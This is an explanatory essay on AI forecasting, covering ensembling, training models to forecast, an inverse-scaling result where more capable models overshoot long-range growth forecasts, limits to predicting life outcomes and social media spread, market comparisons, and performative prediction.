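A language model can give quite different probabilities when it answers the same question again, because it happens to find different articles or overlooks one. Averaging several attempts reduces this error, but with sharply diminishing returns. Suppose one attempt has an excess Brier score of 0.020, half from mistakes that every attempt shares and half from mistakes unique to that attempt. The average of K independent attempts has an excess of

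0.010 + 0.010/K

Averaging two attempts brings it down to 0.015, five to 0.012 and ten to 0.011. No number of attempts gets it below 0.010, because averaging can't remove an error common to all of them. This limit applies only to averaging.

In the Metaculus results, the best single AI system scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of the best two to ten systems scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker systems.

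Results also differ on the best way to combine forecasts. Alur and colleagues found that asking a language model to read all the attempts and choose a final probability worked worse than a simple average, because the model gave too much weight to unusual opinions. It did better when they had it look for disagreements and run new searches to settle them. Murphy tried a version of this second method in preliminary tests and found that the simple average was better. Cassi lets its system revise any forecast that differs greatly from the market price. This improved its ForecastBench score by almost 0.01, more than half of its gap with the superforecasters at the time, but it makes the system more dependent on the market.

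A model can also use more computing on one attempt by reasoning for longer. Metaculus ran eight models at both ordinary and higher reasoning settings, and all eight did better at the higher setting. *FutureSim* (2026) tested five settings of GPT-5.5 on questions drawn from past news. The largest gain in Brier score came from allowing some reasoning instead of none, and the gains levelled off at the highest settings. So for a given model, longer reasoning seems to eventually stop improving accuracy, though a newer model may benefit more from it.

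### Training models to forecast

Developers can also train a model on forecasting questions whose answers are known. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes attempts like the best-scoring ones more likely. The main difficulty is getting enough good questions. Prediction markets have too few, and a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will often be right for bad reasons, so training reinforces bad reasoning.

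In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model to turn about 248,000 news articles into forecasting questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. A second model removed unsuitable questions and clues to the answers, leaving about 52,000 questions. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on these questions, and it matched much larger commercial models in accuracy and in how well its stated probabilities fitted the outcomes.

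Training made the model's forecasts worse when the questions still contained clues to their answers. When the researchers removed the clues but didn't filter out other bad questions, the model needed three times as much data and compute to perform as well as it did with full filtering. Rewarding only correct answers made the model's probabilities less reliable, and rewarding only the Brier score discouraged it from exploring answers to hard questions. The final method combined both rewards.

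A small model can also be trained to search. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Training reduced its search attempts per forecast from 3.8 to 2.25 while making its probabilities more accurate. On 265 test questions it had a Brier-type score of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the running cost. A difference of 0.002 on so few questions means little, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The result is therefore stronger evidence that training lowers the cost of reaching a given accuracy than that it improves on the best systems.

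Little of this work requires a large team. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner of the September Metaculus Cup, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In terms of Bostrom's relation, the last step to winning the Cup took very little optimization power. But Liang started from language models that other companies had spent vastly more to develop, and his figures don't include that spending.

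### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

Parity on ForecastBench means parity on yes-or-no questions, most of which resolve fairly soon. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models did better on such questions but worse on some long-range numerical ones.

Many decisions depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters. They are preparing a new test.

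Someone choosing a policy usually wants to know its effect, and even a perfect conditional forecast may not reveal that. Towns tend to build flood defences when the risk of flooding is rising. If a forecaster knows only that a town will build defences this year, she may correctly conclude that it is more likely than other towns to flood next year, although the defences reduce the risk. To find the effect, she has to compare towns that face the same risk. An AI system can go through many more combinations of such conditions than a person can. At least one company already tries this, but no one has shown how well it works.

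Causal forecasts are hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, which reveals the decision's true effect. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but the experiment may show how much accuracy a system loses on causal questions compared with ordinary ones.

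According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Good forecasters usually start from past frequencies, which may work badly in a field that changes this quickly. Another explanation is that progress on different AI tasks is closely linked, so one misjudgement about its overall speed could cause many wrong forecasts. The record would then contain far fewer independent failures than it seems to.

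Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test, because researchers have to wait for the outcome. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough to check this. Researchers could avoid the wait by asking a model about past decades, if it had learned nothing about what happened in them. Removing every trace of later events from its training text would be difficult, though, and as with the search results in the AIA Forecaster's tests, even a small leak could make the model look better at forecasting than it is.

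## Experiments in which more capable models forecast worse

Researchers can check long-range forecasts about a simulated world without waiting years, because they can run the simulation forward as soon as the forecasts are in. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, the strategy game that the Forecasting Research Institute also uses for causal questions. A model reads a report of about 300 lines on a game at turn 60, including the history of each civilisation's treasury, cities and technologies. It then forecasts the state of the game 30 to 210 turns later.

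On 4,655 yes-or-no questions, more capable models tended to be more accurate at every horizon. The rank correlation between a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and its accuracy was 0.63 at a horizon of 30 turns and 0.56 at 210 turns. A rank correlation is 1 if ranking the models by ECI score and by accuracy gives the same order, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

The same three researchers, Merrill, Lee and Karger, found the opposite for long-range numerical forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?*, released in May 2026, covers 28 models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. Each model gave five percentiles for each quantity, from the 10th to the 90th, and the researchers scored them with CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over every threshold. The correlation between capability and accuracy fell from +0.67 at 30 turns to −0.42 at 210 turns.

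The reversal came from quantities that can fall.

| Quantity forecast 210 turns ahead | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Treasury | −0.46 |
| Territory | −0.36 |
| Population | −0.12 |
| Number of cities | −0.10 |
| Overall score | +0.12 |
| Number of technologies | +0.22 |

Only the treasury result is statistically significant by itself. A treasury dropped more than 40% below its peak in 91% of the games, whereas a civilisation in these games never loses a technology.

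### Overshooting when growth stops

Suppose weekly cases in an outbreak have doubled every week and now stand at 100. A weak model might miss the pattern and forecast 100 weekly cases in ten weeks' time. A more capable model recognises the doubling and forecasts 102,400. If the outbreak peaks early and weekly cases are at 400 by then, the weak model is wrong by 300 and the more capable one by 102,000.

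Merrill and colleagues found this pattern mainly in the upper estimates. More capable models set their 90th percentile higher, while their 10th percentile covered about the same share of outcomes as that of less capable models. At the longest horizon in the games, only 61% of outcomes fell below the average model's 90th percentile, and more capable models came closer to the correct 90%. But when growth stopped, their upper estimates were much too high, and CRPS penalises a forecast more the further off it is.

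To test this explanation, the researchers simulated epidemics in populations of 100,000 to 1 million. Each infected person at first infected between 1.5 and 4 others, and an intervention later cut transmission by 30% to 70%. Models saw 60 days of case numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. It was +0.61 for a second set of series, which rose in a straight line and then crashed, and +0.70 when the straight-line series dropped permanently. The reversal appeared only when growth had been accelerating, so a crash alone was not enough to cause it.

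### Model size and post-training

The 28 models differ in many ways besides capability, so Merrill and colleagues also compared the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training. All four models continued the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series without a crash. The table gives the median CRPS at 210 steps (lower is better).

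| Model | Epidemics | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, after | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, before | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, after | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Before post-training, the larger model's median error was 3.6 times the smaller model's. Post-training barely changed the smaller model's median error, although it made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics. For the larger model, it raised the median error 34-fold. This effect did not appear at 16 steps.

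Some of the forecasts were impossible. Even after the researchers trimmed the most extreme results, the larger post-trained model had an average error of about 4 × 10¹⁶ cases, in populations of at most a million people. The models' input was only a list of numbers, which gave no information about that limit. Meta's post-training also combined several steps, and the comparison can't isolate which one made the forecasts worse.

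### Real epidemics, prices and currencies

The reversal also appeared in real data. Across 60 country series of COVID-19 cases, the correlation was −0.49. Results for house prices in 19 American metropolitan areas and for 12 episodes of hyperinflation were in the same direction, but these samples are small. Merrill and colleagues also chose all three subjects because their growth trends were known to have broken, so the results don't show how often the problem would occur in ordinary use.

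The measles data are better evidence because the researchers did not select severe outbreaks. They used 1,339 state-level series from all 35 American measles seasons between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. The correlation was −0.40 for forecasts 16 weeks ahead. The reversal did not appear for influenza, so outbreaks that grow and then fade don't always produce it.

At 16 weeks, the models usually forecast too few measles cases, which also complicates the idea that capable models simply expect too much growth. On average, 79% of outcomes were above a model's 90th percentile. A minority of forecasts were far too high, and these raised the average errors. Three of the more capable models had average errors above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for some of the best forecasters.

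### Why two fair scores can disagree

The Brier score at one threshold can improve while CRPS gets worse on the same forecasts. Suppose a town turns out to have 300 cases of an illness. A weaker model gave a 50% chance to 100 cases and 50% to 300. A stronger model gave 20% to 100 cases, 40% to 300 and 40% to 2,000.

If the question is whether there will be more than 200 cases, the weaker model's forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and the stronger model's forecast of 80% scores a much better 0.04. But CRPS also scores the forecasts at every other threshold.

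| Thresholds | Weaker model's Brier score | Stronger model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 300 cases | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 300 to 2,000 cases | 0 | 0.16 |
| CRPS (each score times the width of its range) | 50 | 280 |

The stronger model forecasts better at every threshold below 300 but worse at every threshold from 300 to 2,000, a much wider range.

Merrill and colleagues confirmed this on real model output. They used the numerical forecasts for the four game quantities that can fall to calculate the probability that each outcome would exceed the median outcome. The correlation with capability was +0.50 by the Brier score at that threshold and −0.51 by CRPS on the same forecasts. On measles, more capable models did better at all nine thresholds tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Their poor overall scores must therefore come mostly from thresholds that almost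 no outbreak reached. A health official who only needs to know whether cases will pass an ordinary level would still do better with the more capable models, but one who orders supplies to match the upper estimate might do much worse.

Part of the reversal at long horizons could also come from measuring error in cases, even if capable models estimated growth no worse than others. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) showed that this scale penalizes overestimates of growth more than underestimates. If two forecasters miss the growth rate by the same amount ε, one too high and the other too low, then after t days the high forecast has e^(εt) times the error of the low one. With ε at 2 percentage points a day, the ratio is 1.8 after 30 days and 67 after 210 days.

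Bosse and colleagues recommend also scoring forecasts on the logarithm of the number of cases, which treats the two errors equally. In the example above, this changes the scores from 50 and 280 to 0.27 and 0.35, so the stronger model is still worse, but only slightly. When they applied this method to European COVID-19 forecasts, the ranking of models changed, and models were penalized less for missing a downturn.

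A logarithmic score probably wouldn't remove the effect in the Llama comparison. Most of the simulated epidemics should have died down by step 210, so a typical error of 23,000 cases must be a large overshoot on either a linear or a logarithmic scale.

### How far the result extends

The game result does not depend on near-duplicate models from the same developer. When Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families, the correlation strengthened from −0.42 to −0.68. When they instead removed OpenAI's ten models from the full set, it weakened to −0.37, and with so few models left, a correlation of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

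Some of these tests did not name the subject of the forecast, which many real forecasters would know. Telling the models that a series showed COVID-19 cases fixed the problem, though they may also have memorised how the pandemic went. Naming the subject helped somewhat with measles and house prices but not with hyperinflation. Yet when the researchers asked four of the models what had happened in each of the 12 hyperinflation episodes, 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis. In a forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still extrapolated the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

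There is little sign that more reasoning helps, though most models in the epidemic and price tests did very little of it. Among the 11 models that reasoned during the game tests, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.56, stronger than in the full group, although with so few models this could be chance. When the researchers reran three capable models on measles with extended reasoning, the models' errors at 16 weeks changed by less than 5%.

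*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that the answers and confidence of language models trained to forecast news events were largely fixed before the models wrote any reasoning. If the same is true of numerical forecasts, a model may mention that growth could end without changing its numbers.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) seems at first to contradict the reversal. It tested 11 models by asking for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions from the news, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. Intervals from newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models contained the true value more often than those from their predecessors. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79% coverage. More reasoning usually helped, raising Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%.

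The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Merrill and colleagues also found that more outcomes fell below the upper estimates of more capable models, which did worse only when the score counted the size of the misses. Qin and Andriushchenko report a small example of the same trade-off, in which GPT-5.4's intervals contained slightly more outcomes than GPT-5.1's but scored worse on a measure that also penalises wide intervals and distant misses. Few of their questions involve explosive growth, so their study is better evidence about ordinary numerical forecasts than about epidemics.

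No independent team seems to have repeated Merrill and colleagues' work yet. The most capable model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, had an ECI of 155, and developers have released more capable models since.

### Earlier reversals that reversed again

Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" for cases where more capable models do worse on a task. Some of these cases disappeared when larger models were tested. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, retested eleven such tasks from a prize contest, using a model trained with about five times the compute of any in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and still got worse on four.

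In one of those four tasks, a model must treat "998+109" as text and give its first digit. The answer is 9, but a model that can add may calculate 1,107 and answer 1. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models are often just capable enough to do the wrong task, while larger ones can ignore it. When they added one worked example to the prompt, scores on all four tasks levelled off or recovered in the largest model. But recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

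*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the report on the contest, also found the opposite pattern, in which models first got better and then worse at resisting instructions hidden in the text they were processing. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a smaller model that handles images and text had beaten a larger one. When the models reasoned step by step, the smaller model still won in 96 cases and the larger one won in 101. Some of the smaller model's original wins would probably have disappeared on any retest, because a lucky result is unlikely to repeat. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66% and large ones 42%, and limiting the length of answers reversed the ranking.

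Merrill and colleagues think their case is different, because the most capable models they tested were among the worst, and the errors came from relying too heavily on a real trend rather than from a misleading prompt. But extending a trend could play the same role as adding 998 and 109. If so, future models might become good enough to anticipate when growth will end. The results, which cover models up to an ECI of 155, do not show this yet.

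### Rising recalcitrance or a correctable bias?

Rising recalcitrance would make further gains in accuracy harder to achieve, but in these experiments more capable models scored worse. They had not reached the lowest achievable error, because weaker models had lower errors on the same questions with the same information. A developer could recover some of the lost accuracy by using a weaker model for this kind of forecast. The reversal is therefore better described as a bias in how capable models convert information into numerical forecasts.

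Some evidence suggests that developers could correct this problem. Sarfati and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activity of forecasting models, and these estimated the chance that an answer was correct more reliably than the models' stated confidence did. The models therefore contained useful information about uncertainty that was missing from their answers. However, the study did not test upper estimates of growth. The choice of training reward could also matter, since rewarding a model for its Brier score on yes-or-no questions does little to discourage extreme overshoots, whereas rewarding it for its CRPS would discourage them.

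If the town's records show that no earlier outbreak exceeded 500 cases, someone could move the 40% probability that the stronger model gave to 2,000 cases down to 500. This simple correction would reduce the model's CRPS from 280 to 40, better than the weaker model's 50. But it would make the forecast worse in the first outbreak that did pass 500, and for rare events such as hyperinflation there are few past cases for setting a sensible limit.

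## Social outcomes and markets: ceilings and targets that react

The language models that overshot on epidemics had a correctable fault, since weaker models did better with the same information. But when 160 teams competed to predict how children's lives would turn out, the best methods did little better than a very simple one, which suggests that the limit was in the data.

### A contest to predict children's lives

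The contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, used data from a study that has followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020) gave contestants 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9 through tests, home visits, and interviews with parents, teachers and children. For half the families, contestants also saw six outcomes from when the child was 15, and they had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had joined a job-training programme.

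The organisers scored entries by R², the proportion by which a prediction reduces squared error compared with always predicting the average. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² is based on squared error, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would have been from predicting the average for every child.

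A model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The other 12,900 or so variables and the more complex methods added little.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns against comparing R² between the yes-or-no outcomes, because some were much rarer than others. Only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Always forecasting 6% gives a Brier score of 0.056, and a forecast with an R² of 0.05 scores 0.054. Both scores look excellent, but neither forecast does much to identify the families that will be evicted.

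### Where the error comes from

Four years later, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) examined why the predictions of grades were poor. The paper split the error into irreducible error, which here comes from differences between children who gave identical answers on every variable, and learning error, its name for excess error.

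The researchers interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, and deliberately included many children whose grades were far from what the best entry had predicted. Some of the causes they heard about occurred after age 9, too late to be in the data. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed, and the girl dropped out of school. A boy predicted to average 3.15 out of 4 got 1.75, because in the one term that counted he attended his online school from the basement and played video games there.

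Other causes were already present by age 9, but the survey did not capture them. One girl did much better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning. Another girl had answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house, and the girl got 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71.

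These stories identify kinds of error but can't show how much each contributes. Almost any life contains some event that would explain bad grades in hindsight, and children whose grades matched the prediction may have lost a parent too. The researchers reduced one source of bias by not telling the lead interviewer the child's actual or predicted grades. They also found no short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

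Learning error was probably large as well. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and let each pair interact, the model would have 500,500 parameters, with only 2,121 children to learn from. By the K/(2n) rule for simple models, reducing the excess log loss to 0.01 would take data on about 25 million children. A method that correctly assumed most of the parameters were zero would need far fewer children, but it would still have to find which ones were not zero.

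Following more children therefore reduces the learning error without lowering the floor. Asking each child more questions lowers the floor, but it may increase the learning error because there is more to learn from the same number of children.

### What agreement between methods can show

For every outcome in the contest, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to what actually happened. Combining entries barely improved accuracy, and every team found the same families hard to predict.

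If most of the error had come from flaws in particular methods, different methods should have failed on different families, and averaging their predictions should have cancelled some of the mistakes. The agreement between methods therefore suggests that the teams were close to the lowest error possible with these data.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove that the remaining error is irreducible, because the methods could all be missing the same pattern. Suppose a child did well at school exactly when the family had answered "yes" to an even number of 20 particular questions. The irreducible error would be zero. But there are about a million possible sets of answers to 20 questions, so with data on 2,121 children, most standard methods would find no pattern and predict the average for everyone, which means their predictions would agree almost perfectly. Real grades surely don't follow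 a rule like this, but less extreme combinations of variables could go undetected in the same way.

The teams' agreement is even weaker evidence about what richer data would allow. All 160 teams lacked the fact about the helpful neighbour, and the organisers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy. Other kinds of data may contain much that surveys leave out. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and according to its full title, the predictions were about as good as or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. The outcomes differed from those in the Fragile Families contest, so this doesn't show that essays would have helped there.

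A low score can also reflect limited data. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026), the best algorithm reached an R² of only 0.013 when predicting how long individuals would live, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. But it had only basic social and demographic facts, so a doctor with a patient's medical records might do better.

### How far a post will spread

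Predicting which posts become popular is a better test of a ceiling, because social media companies record so much. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) studied 852 million tweets containing links from February 2015. They tried to predict how many retweets each would get, using only what was known before it was posted.

| Information used | R² |
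|---|---|
| The content, and how often earlier tweets of the same link were shared | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | nearly 0.2 |
| The same, plus how often others shared the user's earlier tweets | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete information | 0.48 |

The user's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the features together. Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that most of the remaining variation was due to chance, though they acknowledged that better features or methods might explain more of it.

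Martin and colleagues' comparison with earlier work is a reason for caution about inferring a ceiling from their results. The previous best R², about 0.34, came from a study in which past success was also the most useful feature and the others added little. Someone could have inferred a ceiling from that study too, but Martin and colleagues achieved a higher R² with more data and a stronger method. Part of the gain may have come from the choice of tweets, since the two datasets differ.

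To see what a perfect forecaster could do, they simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of 7 million users. Each post had an appeal, defined as the average number of further people each sharer led to share it. The forecaster knew each post's exact appeal and who had posted it first. With realistic settings and equally appealing posts, R² was 0.93. When appeal averaged 0.2 and varied by 15% between posts, it dropped to 0.60.

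Variety among posts makes prediction harder even for someone who can see it, because the most appealing posts are also the most erratic. In a simple chain where each sharer independently brings in a Poisson-distributed number of others with a mean of 0.5, the total number of sharers averages 2, with a standard deviation of 2. If the mean is 0.9, the total averages 10, but the standard deviation is 30. A few such posts contribute most of the squared error, and no amount of knowledge about the posts removes that error.

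Small errors in estimating appeal also make predictions less accurate. With an appeal of 0.3, the simulated R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in the forecaster's estimate grew from 20% to 30%.

The simulation shows that a ceiling can exist even with perfect information. It does not show where Twitter's ceiling is, because nobody has measured how much real posts vary in appeal. The best model would have captured about half of the predictable variation if the ceiling were 0.93, and 80% if it were 0.60.

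Forecasts get much better once a post has started to spread, just as a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings. Martin and colleagues excluded such forecasts because they don't tell anyone how to make a hit. But early sales are still a new input, like the barometer, and they lower the minimum error a forecaster can reach.

### Markets and simple models

The same question about ceilings came up in a 2026 dispute over whether AI forecasters, which had roughly matched superforecasters, would go far beyond them. One side relied on *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models.

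For American football, their model started from the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and added half the difference between the two teams' recent win rates. If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors 8, the model gave the home team a 70.5% chance. For films, the model used only the number of cinema screens and the number of web searches in the week before release. The baselines treated all games, or all films, alike.

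| Typical error (root mean squared) | Market | Simple model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final points difference | 13.3 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Baseball, probability of a home win | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Films, logarithm of opening takings | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.90 |

The markets beat the simple models by 3% on football and 6% on films. For films, the market's error of 0.65 means missing by a factor of about 1.9, and the simple model's error of 0.69 means missing by a factor of about 2.0. Goel and colleagues concluded that extra information brought steeply diminishing returns and that prediction might have severe limits.

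Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, applied this to AI in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather and expects AI to become only slightly better at it than the best humans. He limits this claim to the next couple of years and allows that a true superintelligence might be different. He also expects AI to far surpass people at most other things, including mathematics and programming. So even if he is right about forecasting, his argument gives little support to Benthall, who treated prediction as the limit on intelligence in general.

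The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think human performance is already close to the irreducible error in several fields, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. He points out that a 3% gain can be large compared with earlier gains. Knowing both teams' records cut the football error by 0.8 points, and the market cut it by another 0.4, half the gain from the records.

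The football market explains 16% of the variation in results (R²), compared with 11% for the simple model, which supports Alexander. The film market explains 88%, compared with 87% for the simple model, which seems to support Reeves. But the film market removed a larger share of the simple model's remaining squared error (11%, compared with 6% for football). Nobody can say which gain was closer to the maximum without knowing the lowest achievable error in each case.

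Alexander also argues that sports are a poor guide because leagues design them to be uncertain, for instance by capping player pay. Goel and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by looking separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, where the markets still beat the simple model by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. The gap was also small for films, which nobody designs to be unpredictable.

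His stronger evidence comes from Metaculus, where professional forecasters beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.13 on the Brier score. The football market beats it by only 0.04, so the sports figure clearly isn't a ceiling for world events. But many questions about world events have nearly certain answers, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, so we can't tell from the larger improvement how much error could still be removed.

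### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander used Metaculus's skill score to estimate how good AI might get at forecasting. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 0 on this scale, according to *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say*. Alexander puts professional forecasters at about 35 and perfect foresight at about 100. He then made three guesses, which he calls anchors, by assuming that AI would improve on the best humans by as much as in some earlier case.

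| AI's lead over the best humans is like... | Highest AI score | Average AI forecast for events that happen, when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| a market's lead over a simple model | 56 | 54% |
| the lead of Samotsvety, a top forecasting team, over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| a chess program's lead over top human players | 85 | 62% |

The first two anchors assume that the next step will be as large as an earlier one. That nearly assumes the point in dispute, because if people are near the floor, no step that large is left.

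The second also depends heavily on Samotsvety's true score. Alexander takes 50 from the team's own published record, which he describes as something of an advertisement. That is 15 points above the professionals, and adding another 15 gives an anchor of 65. One reviewer of his post suggested that 40 was more realistic for messier questions. The team's lead would then be 5 points and the anchor would fall to 45, which is below the 50 Alexander started with.

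The chess anchor starts from the handicap a top player needs to compete with the best programs. This has grown from about one pawn in the late 1990s to 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three. He estimates that three pawns are worth three times the gap between a world champion and an average grandmaster. For forecasting, he substitutes three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. If that gap is 5 points instead of 15, this anchor drops to about 55.

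A deeper problem with the comparison is also that chess can't show how much of the gap between professional forecasters and a perfect score is irreducible. In chess, both players see the whole board and no dice are involved, so better calculation can in principle always find the best move. The gap between human and perfect play is therefore entirely excess error, while in forecasting part of the gap would remain however good the forecaster.

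Alexander acknowledges that the scale is logarithmic, so equal steps in score don't represent equal amounts of progress, and that some of his conversions are rough calculations made with AI's help. The anchors seem best read as examples of what "somewhat better than the best humans" could mean, and they provide little evidence that AI will reach that level.

### What a few points are worth

When the market forecast is 50% and a predictor's forecasts average 54% across the events that happened, the gain is larger than it sounds, because the forecasts behind that average must differ from the market by more than four points.

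Suppose that whenever the market says 50%, an AI system says either 50% + s or 50% − s, equally often, and that events happen as often as it says. For events that do happen, the AI will have given the higher figure with probability 0.5 + s. Its average forecast for those events is therefore

(0.5 + s)² + (0.5 − s)² = 0.5 + 2s²

An average of 54% requires s to be about 0.14, so the system forecasts 64% half the time and 36% the other half. Its Brier score on these questions is 0.25 − s², or 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. That 0.02 improvement is larger than the 0.016 a year by which the best models had been improving on ForecastBench, although questions at 50% have the most room for improvement. An average of 62% would require forecasts of about 74% or 26%, and the Brier score would be 0.19.

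How much a better forecast helps depends on the decision. Suppose a wholesaler will lose $100,000 if dock workers strike, unless she pays in advance to store extra goods. The market's estimate of the chance of a strike is 50%, and the better system's estimate is either 64% or 36%.

| Cost of storage | Expected cost using the market | Expected cost using the better system | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
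| $50,000 | $50,000 | $43,000 | $7,000 |
| $60,000 | $50,000 | $48,000 | $2,000 |
| $70,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

If storage costs $70,000, a 64% chance of a strike is still too low to justify the expense, so the better forecast never changes her decision.

Goel and colleagues thought that gains of a few percent would rarely matter in politics or business, where big decisions are infrequent and other mistakes are often larger. They made an exception for gambling and high-speed trading, where someone can use a small advantage thousands of times. Alexander replies that people often consult a market to find out whether something is 55% or 75% likely, so getting a few points closer is useful. He adds that a system capable of such gains might spot risks that nobody had thought to ask about. That could be worth more than the better probabilities, but no forecasting contest has tested this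 ability.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Alexander suggests that for a sufficiently intelligent forecaster, some questions, such as whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, might involve almost no randomness. But if people trusted a forecast of mass unemployment, governments might pass laws to prevent the job losses. The forecaster would then have to predict the effect of the forecast.

In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction. Ordinary learning assumes that forecasts don't affect the process that produces outcomes. In performative prediction, publishing a forecast changes that process, so a model that fitted past data can be wrong as soon as people use it.

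Suppose a traffic app forecasts the delay on a bridge. With no forecast the delay would be 40 minutes, but every minute of forecast delay persuades enough drivers to go another way to cut the real delay by half a minute. If the forecast is f, the delay is

40 − 0.5f

The app first forecasts a 40-minute delay, and the actual delay is 20 minutes. It then forecasts 20, and the delay is 30. If it keeps forecasting the latest delay, its next forecasts are 30, 25 and 27.5, and they settle at 26.7 minutes, the only forecast that is still correct after people react to it.

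If each extra minute in the forecast cut the actual delay by a full minute, the same method would never settle. A forecast of 40 minutes would lead to no delay, the next forecast of 0 would lead to a 40-minute delay, and the app would be wrong by 40 minutes every day. A forecast of 20 minutes would be accurate, but the app wouldn't reach it by copying the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining settles if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast.

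A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. For example, a bank might have a 5% chance of failing if no one makes a forecast, but have customers who withdraw money when they read that it is in danger. If each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.9 points to the risk, the only forecast that matches the resulting risk is 50%, because 5 + 0.9 × 50 = 50. That forecast would be perfectly calibrated, but the bank would be ten times as likely to fail as without a forecast.

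So a useful forecast can turn out to be inaccurate. If a school gives extra help to 100 pupils who would each have a 30% chance of dropping out without it, and only 15 drop out, the forecasts will look badly wrong even though they helped the school prevent dropouts. Anyone who later trains a model on those records may also conclude that such pupils were never at much risk.

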